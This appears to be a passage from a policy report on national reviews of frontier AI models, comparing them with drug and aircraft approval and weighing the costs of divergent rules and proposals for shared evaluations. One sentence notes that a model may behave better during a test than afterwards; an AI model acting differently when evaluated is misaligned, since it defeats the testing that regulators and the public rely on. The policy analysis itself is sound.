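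Countries that had accepted AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine disagreed about who should receive it. Germany's vaccine committee at first recommended it only for people under 65, because the trials had included few older people. In March 2021, after reports of rare but dangerous blood clots, the committee recommended it only for people aged 60 and over. British advisers suggested in April that adults under 30 take a different vaccine, and in May they raised the age to 40. Denmark stopped using it. The EMA maintained that its benefits outweighed its risks.

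Most of these decisions can be defended. Officials worried about the clots mainly in younger adults, who were also the least likely to die of COVID-19, and Denmark had its epidemic under control and other vaccines to use. Countries could not have all reached the same decision from the same clinical data, because the decision also depended on local conditions. Governments might differ over an AI model for similar reasons. A country with old, badly protected hospital computers is at greater risk from a model that is good at hacking than a country that has already fixed its systems.

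Britain and Switzerland disagreed about how much evidence was enough for approval. Waiting for more evidence delays a medicine's benefits, which was unusually harmful in a pandemic. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study of drug regulation, found that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### How aviation authorities rely on one another

Aviation authorities build on the approval of the manufacturer's home authority. The authority where an aircraft is designed examines the design and issues a type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. Authorities elsewhere then validate the certificate by checking selected parts of the design and accepting the home authority's work on the rest.

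Bilateral agreements set out how much of an aircraft's certification a second authority should check. Under the agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since 2011, the second authority concentrates on new technology and areas where the two sets of rules differ. Certifying an airliner takes years and a large staff of specialist engineers, so most countries could not repeat the work.

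The FAA and EASA also rely on each other's cooperation. European officials accept American work on Boeing aircraft knowing that Airbus wants the same treatment in the United States. If either agency began repeating all of the other's tests, its own side's manufacturer would probably face repeated tests abroad.

### The 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX and EASA validated the certificate. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

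Other authorities would normally have followed the FAA's lead on the Boeing 737 MAX. But China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and EASA, Britain, Australia and Singapore acted a day later, while the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019. The authorities also lifted their bans separately.

| Authority | Grounding | Permission to return | Conditions |
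|---|---|---|---|
| United States (FAA) | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | New MCAS software that compares two sensors, changes to wiring, simulator training for pilots |
| Europe (EASA) | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | Similar changes and training, a procedure for silencing a false stall warning, a temporary ban on using the autopilot for some precision landings |
| China (CAAC) | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021; Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023 | Similar changes to the aircraft, new training for pilots |

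Trust in the FAA had fallen for good reason. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing employees, acting for the agency, had done much of the certification work. EASA therefore reviewed the flight controls itself and sent its own pilots to fly the modified aircraft. EASA's director said it would also examine later American designs more closely.

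EASA finished its review 70 days after the FAA, and China finished more than a year after. Relations between Washington and Beijing were poor throughout, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the Chinese delay was about safety. The loss of trust delayed Boeing in each market, but the authorities ended up approving almost the same aircraft. Boeing did not have to build one version for Europe and another for China, because the extra European conditions mostly concerned how pilots flew it.

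EASA could stop trusting the FAA without banning the aircraft indefinitely, because it had engineers, access to Boeing's design documents and a plane to test. A country that relied entirely on the FAA would have had to keep trusting it, ban the aircraft indefinitely or copy another regulator's decision. Governments that rely on American reviews of AI models would be in a similar position if they had no testers of their own.

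### Why AI models do not fit the drug pattern

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. They argue that it works for medicines because regulators can identify the product and its maker, know which harms to look for, and can observe both the tests and any attempt to sell without permission. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

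A molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or customer can change a model by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Regulators would have to decide which changes create a new product. The FDA already approves software with narrower uses, including more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). Regulators can test a device that looks for tumours in scans against that stated purpose, whereas people use a general model for many different tasks.

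There is also no agreed test of whether a frontier model is safe. Drug reviewers have decades of data on liver damage and statistical methods to estimate how often a new drug will cause it. AI testers often rely on adversarial testing (red-teaming), which Carpenter and Ezell compare with the stress tests that banking supervisors ran before 2008. Those tests missed the crisis because nobody had imagined a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than afterwards. In 1990, drug regulators could harmonise methods that scientists already trusted, but a common file for AI models would contain results whose meaning experts still dispute.

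Frontier AI also develops faster than medicine. A 306-day review is tolerable for a medicine that took years to develop and has years of patent protection left, but it is more than six times as long as the median model has held the lead on Epoch AI's index. Even Project Orbis, which is fast for medicine, would be far too slow for frontier models.

The main thing drug regulators share is trial results, so the EMA can read the same data as the FDA and disagree with its conclusion. A foreign AI tester cannot do this with the American benchmark because it is classified. EASA's recovery from the 737 MAX affair would have been much harder if the evidence had been kept secret in the same way.

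Refusing approval may also achieve less for a model than for a drug. A rejected drug usually goes unused, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, while thieves could copy the weights of a rejected model and run it elsewhere. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no authority can recall every copy. But a developer can withdraw a closed model worldwide within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas airlines had to modify each 737 MAX separately.

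### Few developers in few countries

The AI industry looks structured more like aviation than medicine. A handful of companies build the leading models, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in industries with few firms. Such companies have good reason to stay on friendly terms with a regulator, because it will soon be reviewing another of their products. An AI developer may return after a few months, compared with several years for a drug company, so AI developers could have reason to cooperate even with a reviewer that has no formal powers.

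But cooperation in aviation depends on Europe accepting Boeing aircraft in return for the United States accepting Airbus. Frontier AI has no equivalent exchange, because nearly all the most capable models come from the United States. The US government needs other countries to certify few foreign models, so it gives up little when it refuses to share test results or asks developers to keep new models from Britain. Anyone proposing an aviation-style AI agency, or mutual recognition of AI tests, would have to find another reason for the United States to take part. Britain can offer expert testers and the EU a large market, but neither is as direct a trade as the one in aviation.

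Carpenter and Ezell think common minimum rules would matter far more for AI than they do for medicines, since a dangerous model in one country can harm people in others. They also see a drawback, which is that common rules would limit how much regulators can learn from trying different approaches. In medicine, separate rules did not produce a race to the bottom. European countries long had weaker standards than the United States but moved towards the American ones, and many observers now consider the European standards stricter. However, this took decades, and drug companies could not avoid the FDA without giving up the world's most profitable market.

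Even the FDA struggles to enforce its rules. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 31% of the follow-up studies they owed. They conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet, though policy and better tests could create them. *Certified Safe* is more supportive of approval but also lists several steps governments would need to take before applying it to frontier models.

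Drug law developed in a similar order. In 1906, Congress gave the government power to act against medicines already on sale. It required evidence of safety before sale in 1938 and evidence of effectiveness in 1962. The 1938 law followed the deaths of about 100 Americans from a poisonous antibiotic syrup, and the 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster. Carpenter and Ezell warn that AI regulators may not be able to learn from disasters in the same way, because the worst failures could be hard to recover from.

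## How divergent rules change where and how frontier models are built and sold

Drug companies put up with slow American reviews because they could not afford to lose American customers. An AI developer faces a similar choice in each country whose rules it dislikes, but it has more options. It can change a model's behavior in one market fairly cheaply, and it can profit from a model it never sells.

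### A developer's choices

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One model that meets the strictest rules | The rules differ only in degree, and a second version would be expensive | Every customer gets restrictions that one government wanted |
| Regional versions | The change comes late in development, such as an extra filter | The developer has more versions to test and maintain |
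| A later launch in some countries | The market is worth the wait | Customers may sign up with a rival first |
| No launch in some countries | Compliance costs more than the market would bring in | The developer gives up those sales |
| Moving training or staff | The rule applies to work inside the territory | Moving is slow, and customers' countries still apply their own rules |
| Keeping the model internal | The model is valuable for research or too risky to sell | It earns nothing directly |

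Moving training abroad lets a developer avoid only rules on development, such as a licence for very large training runs. If a country requires a test before a model goes on sale there, moving does not avoid the test, because the sale triggers it.

British copyright law restricts copying inside Britain. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over an image generator trained on its pictures. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected its argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy. Under that ruling, which a higher court could still overturn, a developer can train a model abroad and then offer it to British users.

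A company remains subject to its home government wherever it puts its data centres. Under American law, sending a model's weights abroad is itself an export. To escape American control, an American developer would have to move its headquarters and much of its staff as well as its computers, and probably find new investors.

### What a market has to be worth

A simple example shows when a developer will skip a country. Suppose a model sells for 180 days before a successor replaces it, and a national review delays its launch by 60 days. The developer loses a third of its sales in that country and spends $50 million complying with the review. This example leaves out all other costs.

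| Sales in six months with no delay | Sales after a 60-day delay | Left after compliance costs |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $667 million | $617 million |
| $200 million | $133 million | $83 million |
| $75 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $50 million | $33 million | A loss of $17 million |

The developer launches in the billion-dollar market and skips the one worth $50 million, because a market must be worth at least $75 million for a launch to break even. If officials approved the model instantly, the break-even point would be $50 million, so the delay alone makes launching unprofitable in countries whose markets are worth between $50 million and $75 million.

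Governments of small markets therefore have less power to set terms. The government of the billion-dollar market could keep the cost at $50 million and extend its review to 170 days, and the developer would still come out slightly ahead. The government of the $50 million market could not impose that cost even if its review took no time. A 60-day review that cost $5 million would leave the developer with $28 million, and the cost could fall that low if officials accepted documents the developer had already written for a larger market.

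Countries gain power by acting together. If six markets worth $50 million each shared one review, the developer would be left with $150 million. The EU has this advantage over its member states, most of which would be small markets on their own.

The numbers are assumptions, and real decisions involve more factors. The cost of running the model for customers would raise the break-even point. If a developer already sells an older model, customers keep paying for it during a delay, so the developer loses less by waiting but also gains less from launching the new one.

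### Late launches in Europe

The best measurements of launch gaps come from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which produced the British and European delay figures that Smith cited. According to Euronews (2026), its researchers examined 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, about 41 of these models (11%) launched late or not at all in the EU, and about 26 (7%) in Britain.

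The most capable models mostly reached the EU and Britain on time. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that Britain never had to wait for the model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. In the EU, the web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late while that model led the index, but European programmers could use it through the API from the start. The delay applied to the whole Claude app, which Anthropic had not yet opened to EU users when it released Opus in March 2024. Meta had the highest share of late or missing releases of any company, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

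Delays have generally become less common. GovAI suggests that this is because companies have built up their compliance departments and because European and British regulators have clarified how data-protection law applies to language models. Both explanations are inferences from the timing.

European privacy law seems to have delayed frontier model releases more than AI law has. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that most of the regulatory delays were due to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. The paper reports no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases, but warns that enforcement could do so later. Its data end in May 2026, before the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models and before Executive Order 14409, so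 the study does not measure the effect of either review regime in operation.

Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act. Rates of delay in the two places differed by four percentage points, which suggests that something besides the text of the privacy law affected delays, perhaps how each regulator applied it. Two places are too few to identify the cause. The comparison also cannot test the worked case's prediction for small countries, because Britain and the EU are both large markets.

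Three well-known cases show how hard it can be to establish why a product was late.

| Product | Arrival in the EU | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | July 2023, 114 days after the United States | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | March 2025, 154 days after the United States | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Withheld from 2024 | GDPR |

The evidence is strongest for Bard because a regulator confirmed part of the account. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google in the EU, said in June 2023 that Google had not shown it an assessment of the privacy risks, and Google postponed the EU launch. Google had released Bard in Britain on the same day as in the United States, although Britain's privacy law is similar to the EU's.

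Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for delaying Apple Intelligence on European iPhones. The act is an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. Europeans could already use Apple Intelligence on Macs, which the requirement did not cover, and this supports Apple's explanation. However, the update that brought the features to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so many customers would have had to wait anyway. Apple gave the same reason for withholding iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control a phone from a computer and was still unavailable in the EU in September 2025, according to Euronews (2025).

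Meta planned to train its AI on Europeans' public posts unless they objected, and it sent more than two billion notifications about the plan. CEPA recounts that Meta paused the plan when the Irish regulator objected, then kept its new multimodal Llama, which could process images and sound as well as text, out of Europe. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" and continued to offer text-only Llama models there. Only Meta knows how much the dispute influenced its decision, and a company in conflict with a regulator has a reason to make the rules look burdensome.

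These three cases are evidence that legal disputes can delay AI products in one region. They support the argument about pre-deployment reviews only by analogy, since none of the products was late because officials were testing it for dangerous capabilities.

ACT, a trade group for app developers, reports that six in ten start-ups and small firms in the EU and Britain have faced delayed access to frontier models. This can be consistent with GovAI's much lower figure of 11%. If each new model had an 11% chance of arriving late, a company that followed eight releases would have a 61% chance of at least one delay. GovAI's count is the better measure of how often delays occur, because ACT campaigns on behalf of the firms it surveyed and those firms described their own experience.

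Small companies may also have to change what they sell. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* cites a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or weakened features to comply with requirements, while 60% said they had not. Some of the affected features could have been harmful, and the survey does not separate them from useful ones.

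### What the GDPR did to apps and investment

Economists have had more time to study the GDPR than any AI law. The GDPR applies to companies anywhere in the world that handle the personal data of people in the EU, so it works much like a market-access rule.

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, more than a third of the apps in Google's Play Store disappeared, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) bases these figures on 4.1 million apps tracked from 2016 to 2019. In its model, developers launch an app if they expect revenue to exceed the cost of development, but they cannot predict well which apps will succeed. A law that raises costs and lowers revenue therefore keeps out some future hits along with the failures. The data fit this account, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000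 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches.

The study also estimates that consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps in the long run. That figure comes from the study's model rather than observation, and it leaves out any gains from better privacy.

It is hard to tell how much of the fall the GDPR caused, because the law's worldwide reach left the economists without a good comparison group of unaffected apps. Other changes in the Play Store at the time could therefore have affected their results. They also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. These figures also suggest that the law reduced the number of apps, but they are smaller than the measured fall, partly because the survey could not reach developers who had gone out of business.

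Frontier developers can pay for a data-protection lawyer, but the maker of a free app with a few hundred users cannot. The results are therefore a better guide to how stricter rules might affect small companies that build on frontier models than to how they might affect OpenAI or Google.

Investors also became more cautious. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, reports that European technology start-ups saw declines in both the number of deals and the amounts raised, relative to start-ups in the United States and the rest of the world. Most of the decline came after the law took effect in 2018 rather than when legislators adopted it in 2016, and INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* dates it to the first year of enforcement.

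Accounts of the size of the drop differ. AdExchanger gives 36% for the published study. An advocacy group's press release on PR Newswire about an earlier version reported 26.1% fewer monthly deals and 33.8% less money per deal. These are short-run effects, and investment could have recovered once companies understood what the law required.

A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated European investors from American ones. It used data from 2014 to 2019 and compared the change in the EU with the change in the United States. The number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%. Deals by European investors fell by 12.98%, but that result was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join European deals as junior partners, presumably because a local partner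 understood the law better.

These findings measure where investors put their money, though they are sometimes used to argue that regulation drives companies abroad. Jia and colleagues predict that promising start-ups may eventually leave the EU in search of finance, but their data do not test this. The working paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors received support from Data Catalyst, an organisation that promotes the data economy.

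### The cost of many regulators

The GDPR studies measure the effect of one demanding law, but the fragmentation argument is about many authorities. *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2022) is closer to that argument because it studies American companies regulated by several federal agencies.

They used software to sort the full text of the US government's daily record of regulatory activity from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics. For each topic, they measured how widely regulation was spread across agencies and how much of each company's annual report dealt with it. A company scored high on fragmentation if its business depended on topics that many agencies regulated.

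When a company's fragmentation score rose, its costs also rose, and its productivity, profits and growth fell in the following year. The effects were modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation (a typical difference from the average) lowered productivity by about 3% of a standard deviation and profitability by about 5% of a standard deviation. The quantity of regulation had little relationship with productivity. Fragmentation also discouraged new companies from entering an industry and, according to the version that Kalmenovitz and colleagues published in the Journal of Finance in 2025, made small companies more likely to leave.

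The economists found that fragmentation raised companies' costs. They also considered whether companies might benefit from having several regulators, since a company might follow the most lenient agency and agencies might then compete to be lenient (a "race to the bottom"). If that were common, fragmentation should have lowered costs.

The harm was much smaller when agencies wrote their documents jointly, so inconsistent demands appear to hurt companies more than repeated ones. This suggests that AI developers would have less trouble with four governments running the same test than with four asking for different safeguards. The comparison is imperfect because an American company cannot escape a federal agency without leaving the United States, while an AI developer can avoid the cost of a small country's rules by not selling there, which leaves residents without the product.

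Surveys of companies give larger estimates of the cost. IFAC's *Patchwork Financial Regulation a $780 Billion Drag on the Economy* (2018) describes a survey of more than 250 regulatory and compliance leaders at major financial institutions. Respondents put the cost of regulatory divergence at 5–10% of turnover, and the survey's sponsors used their answers to estimate a worldwide total of $780 billion. Small institutions were twice as likely as large ones to report very high costs. About half of respondents said the expense had taken resources away from managing risk.

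IFAC represents the accountancy profession, and its partner in the survey, Business at OECD, is a business lobby separate from the OECD. The respondents worked in departments that deal with divergent rules, so they know the subject well but have little reason to give a low figure. Banks also face far more regulation than AI developers do, so the 5–10% can't be assumed to hold for frontier AI. In the OECD's own 2025 survey, business organisations generally thought regulation harmed competitiveness, investment and innovation, but in more than half of the countries they also thought it helped to protect consumers. That survey collected opinions about regulation in general and did not estimate the cost of divergence.

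Large companies may do better than small ones when rules diverge, even though everyone pays more. Faveri and colleagues point to the 1990s, when the mobile phone industry split between two incompatible standards, GSM and CDMA. Qualcomm, Nokia and Verizon thrived, while small manufacturers could not afford to support both. Qualcomm is an awkward example because it held important patents on CDMA and profited directly from that standard. But the general point is consistent with the worked case, since a fixed cost of $50 million is a smaller share of a large company's sales.

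### Where developers build frontier models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, the first American state to pass a frontier AI law. None had left the state in response by early December 2026. Leaving would probably not have exempted them from the law, because they would still have had Californian customers. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. Mistral is in Paris, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou.

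Computing power is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it knew of, and China about 15%. These shares are uncertain because its database covered only 10–20% of the world's total. They also count machines by location, which is not always where the companies using them are based.

Venture capital explains part of this pattern. Jia and colleagues report that annual venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.7% of GDP in the United States and 0.2% in the EU. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU. This gap existed before the AI Act, and even the largest estimates of the GDPR's effect are too small to account for it.

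Where companies can build and train models also depends on chips and electricity. American export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, which affects where they can train a model more directly than any safety law does. Developers also need a lot of power in one place. For several years Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin because electricity was short, so a company that wanted to build there had to go elsewhere, however relaxed the AI rules were.

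Talent is more mobile. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China. Many of them now work in the United States. Researchers seem to move to laboratories with money and computing power, although immigration rules determine who can do so.

No study has separated the effects of all these factors on frontier AI, and there may be too few developers to do so. The evidence still supports treating safety rules as a minor influence on location so far. The AI Act gives developers little reason to train outside Europe, because one that moved a training run from Bavaria to Texas would still have to comply when it sold the model in Europe.

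### Whether strict rules drive development abroad

AI companies have argued that divergent rules affect where frontier models are built and sold. In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned that "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies move to places with lenient rules, would shift AI development to countries with little oversight. It told the British government that investment in AI infrastructure and talent would go to places whose rules encourage AI. Castro adds that American pre-approval would burden American companies while foreign models remained available online. These are all predictions, and OpenAI has an interest in lawmakers believing them.

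Companies' threats to leave a market have not reliably predicted what they do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might have to leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He disputes this belief, partly because he thinks the costs of regulation are exaggerated. He relies on Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. She accepts that digital regulation does impose costs, especially on small firms.

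China is the best evidence for his view. Its regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while they completed a security assessment, yet China has the strongest AI developers outside the United States. The strict review delayed a product but did not drive the industry out of the country. However, Chinese developers could not easily have left, because their staff and most of their customers were in China. A company that is based in a small country and sells abroad might be quicker to move.

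Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. He cites an investor survey as early data on AI regulation, but the investors were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He also notes that British financial companies in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of new products, attracted more investment than their peers. But regulators choose which companies enter, so those companies may have been better prospects from the start.

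He concedes that badly designed rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year according to a study he cites, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. He therefore argues that how a rule is designed matters more than whether it exists. This is reasonable, but it makes his thesis hard to test, since anyone can call a rule badly designed after it has failed.

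Abiri's other main argument is that technological leads in AI are too short to justify giving up safety. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A lead that lasts a few months may be worth little to a government worried about national security, which weakens the case for national deregulation. A short lead also makes delays more expensive for companies, which helps explain why developers oppose slow reviews.

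The threat of relocation can influence lawmakers even if no company moves. Abiri reports that Britain postponed its AI bill partly because ministers feared that prescriptive rules would scare off investment. If many governments reasoned like this, each might adopt weaker rules than it wanted. But some governments are strengthening oversight. Illinois has legislated for audits that California and New York left out, and Australia is planning a new regulator while it tries to attract data centres.

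The pressure on countries to weaken their rules depends on the type of rule. They have little reason to weaken a market-access rule to attract a laboratory, because the laboratory would face the same rule wherever it settled. They have more reason to weaken rules on training. A United States licence requirement for large training runs would seriously test the relocation argument, because it would apply to most frontier developers. To move, those developers would have to find chips, electricity and capital abroad, and they would still have to consider American customers and export law.

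### Open weights and domestic models

A government that refuses to approve an open-weight model cannot easily keep it out, because residents can download the files from abroad. Regulators still have some control, since the largest models need expensive hardware and most people use them through a hosting company. They can order a local host to remove a model, but they can do little about a business that runs its own copy.

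Open models reduce fragmentation because people in every country can get the same files, but they also increase it because anyone can retrain a model to suit local laws or tastes. The retrained model may behave quite differently from the version that a foreign government tested. Customers who would otherwise wait 60 days for a closed American model can also start using an open one at once, and some will stay with it after the closed model becomes available.

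The Fable 5 shutdown gave foreign customers another reason to look for alternatives. An article on Mondaq reported that Anthropic had updated its privacy policy to say it might collect users' citizenship and nationality, which could help it carry out a future order aimed only at foreigners. The Brussels think tank CEPS responded to the shutdown with *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn't building* (2026).

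For most businesses, a backup makes more sense than a complete switch. Suppose a company loses $100,000 each day its AI model is unavailable and expects one 19-day shutdown every five years. Its expected loss is $380,000 a year. The company should be willing to pay up to that amount for a reliable alternative, but it should not replace a much better American model with a weaker one if the drop in quality would cost it more. Legion Legaltech, which sued over the loss of access for its Canadian teams, may value reliability more than a company that uses AI only to draft emails does.

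Governments have non-financial reasons to pay for domestic frontier models, such as keeping hospitals and the armed forces running during a dispute with Washington. If several did so, more governments would have a leading developer under their jurisdiction. Each could impose development rules or cut off foreign users, as the United States did in June 2026. A customer using models from three countries would be less exposed to any one government's decisions, but its suppliers would have to satisfy three sets of national rules and perhaps make different versions for each market.

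A cheaper approach is to adapt an existing open-weight model. No foreign government can switch off a copy that already runs on local computers. But the government of the developer's home country can still stop the developer from publishing the next model, and China's new registration of AI technology exports suggests that Beijing may want that option. If countries choose a Chinese model to avoid depending on Washington, it could give them the political answers its developer trained it to give to pass Chinese tests. They could retrain the model to remove some of those answers, but would need skilled testers to find them.

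## Proposals to make national reviews compatible

Governments could make their separate reviews less burdensome for developers without agreeing on a single law. The proposals range from sharing test software to letting an international body decide for everyone. This table orders them by how much authority a government gives up.

| Proposal | What governments exchange | Who decides on the model | Problem it addresses |
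|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Tasks, software and scoring rules | Each government | A little duplicate work |
| Portable evaluation reports | Results, with enough detail for another government to use them | Each government | Duplicate work |
| Joint testing | Staff, access to the model and results | Each government | Duplicate work and sequence |
| Reliance | Findings that count as evidence | Each government | Duplicate work and part of the wait |
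| Mutual recognition | Results or decisions that replace the other government's own | The government that reviews first, on whatever the agreement covers | Duplicate work and sequence, plus conflicting conditions if the agreement covers decisions |
| International certifier | One certificate | The certifier | All three, if governments drop their own conditions |

Sequence here means the wait that builds up when one government starts only after another has finished.

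Most of the proposals leave each government's conditions for release unchanged. Suppose two governments run the same test and agree that a model completes 30% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. If one allows release below 40% and the other only below 20%, they will still reach different decisions after sharing the result. The developer can add safeguards until the model meets the stricter limit, but only the governments can agree on a common limit.

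### Common methods and the international network

Governments do much of their work on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later renamed it to reflect a narrower focus on the science of measuring models.

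UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members agreed on when they met in San Diego in 2025. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should also report how uncertain the results are and check whether a model behaves differently in other languages. Members and companies did not agree on how flexible a report template should be or what evaluators should keep secret. They also had no accepted way to test a whole AI system, such as an agent with tools, rather than just the model inside it.

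The network has also run joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to invent facts not in a supplied text. A second exercise tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, and a later one tested agents. The models in the first two exercises were convenient for comparing methods because anyone could download them, but this also meant the testers did not have to negotiate access to an unreleased model or protect dangerous findings.

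Small differences in testing methods can greatly change a result. A model that succeeds at a task in 5% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time. One laboratory could honestly call the model incapable while another calls it dangerous, so agreeing on the number of attempts is useful even if governments never share results.

### What a second regulator needs to know

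An evaluation report is portable if a regulator in another country can use it without repeating the tests. To make a report portable, testers need to record at least five things.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters to another regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, its safeguards and its standing instructions | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model, but a result for one could be wrong for the other |
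| Access | Whether testers had the weights or only the API, which safeguards were off, and for how long | Finding no flaw in a protected model reveals little about an unprotected one |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools, attempts and extra training used to bring out the model's abilities | A half-hearted attempt can make a capable model look harmless |
| Hazards | Which dangers the testers examined and which they left out | A cyber test alone would not cover the four dangers in the European code |
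| Statistics | The number of tasks and attempts, the success rate and the uncertainty | A small sample can hide a serious risk |

The network's principles cover elicitation, statistics and the purpose of a test, but do not specifically mention the model's version or the testers' access. Access will be harder to standardise, because the European Commission can demand a model's weights while AISI gets only what a developer offers.

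Accurate statistics can still mislead. Two sets of testers could both truthfully report that a model never succeeded at a dangerous task, even if one made 20 independent attempts and the other made 300. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the model's true success rate could be as high as 14% after 20 failures, but only about 1% after 300.

Testers should also report their measurements separately from their verdicts. A foreign regulator can apply its own limit to a 30% success rate, but it cannot use a verdict of "acceptable" unless it knows what the first government was willing to accept.

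Governments may not need a treaty to start exchanging such reports. A developer could attach AISI's findings to the model report it sends to the EU's AI Office, if AISI agreed. The developer would choose which findings to pass on, so the AI Office would want to confirm with AISI that it had received all of them.

### Joint testing and reliance

Joint testing lets four governments start testing a model on the same day instead of one after another, but each government must accept that the others will see the model at the same time. The White House was unwilling to accept this in September 2026, when it asked companies to keep new models from AISI until American testing was complete.

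With reliance, the second government reads the first one's report and runs only the extra tests it needs. Suppose a full review takes 30 days and a check of another government's review takes seven. If one government does the full review and three others then check it simultaneously, the developer waits 37 days. Four full reviews in parallel would take only 30 days, but they would require 120 days of work in total, compared with 51 under reliance. Reliance therefore mainly saves staff time, and it speeds up a launch only if the full reviews would otherwise happen one after another.

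*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford policy brief, sorts the work of Britain's AISI and the EU's AI Office into four levels of engagement. At the closest level, collaboration, the two bodies work on a problem together. Under coordination they adapt their separate work to each other, under communication they only keep each other informed, and under separation they act alone.

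The brief recommended joint tests of models already on the market, a clear policy on who evaluates which systems, and mutual recognition of evaluation results. In March 2025 the partnership would have been lopsided, since AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. Thurnherr and colleagues also recommended keeping separate any tests that need sensitive information or special access to a model, such as pre-release tests for national security threats, because each extra recipient is another target for thieves. This precaution is reasonable, but it excludes from cooperation the reviews most likely to delay a frontier model.

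Developers voluntarily let AISI test their models, and they might become less willing to do so if AISI passed every finding to the AI Office, which can fine them 3% of their worldwide turnover. The brief touches on this obstacle when it notes that AISI handles companies' proprietary information while the AI Office is a regulator. An agreement could limit what the AI Office may do with shared findings, but European officials would find it hard to ignore evidence that a company had broken the law.

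Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026. According to the text published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they will work on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". They will also hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. Sensitive reports can be shared through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

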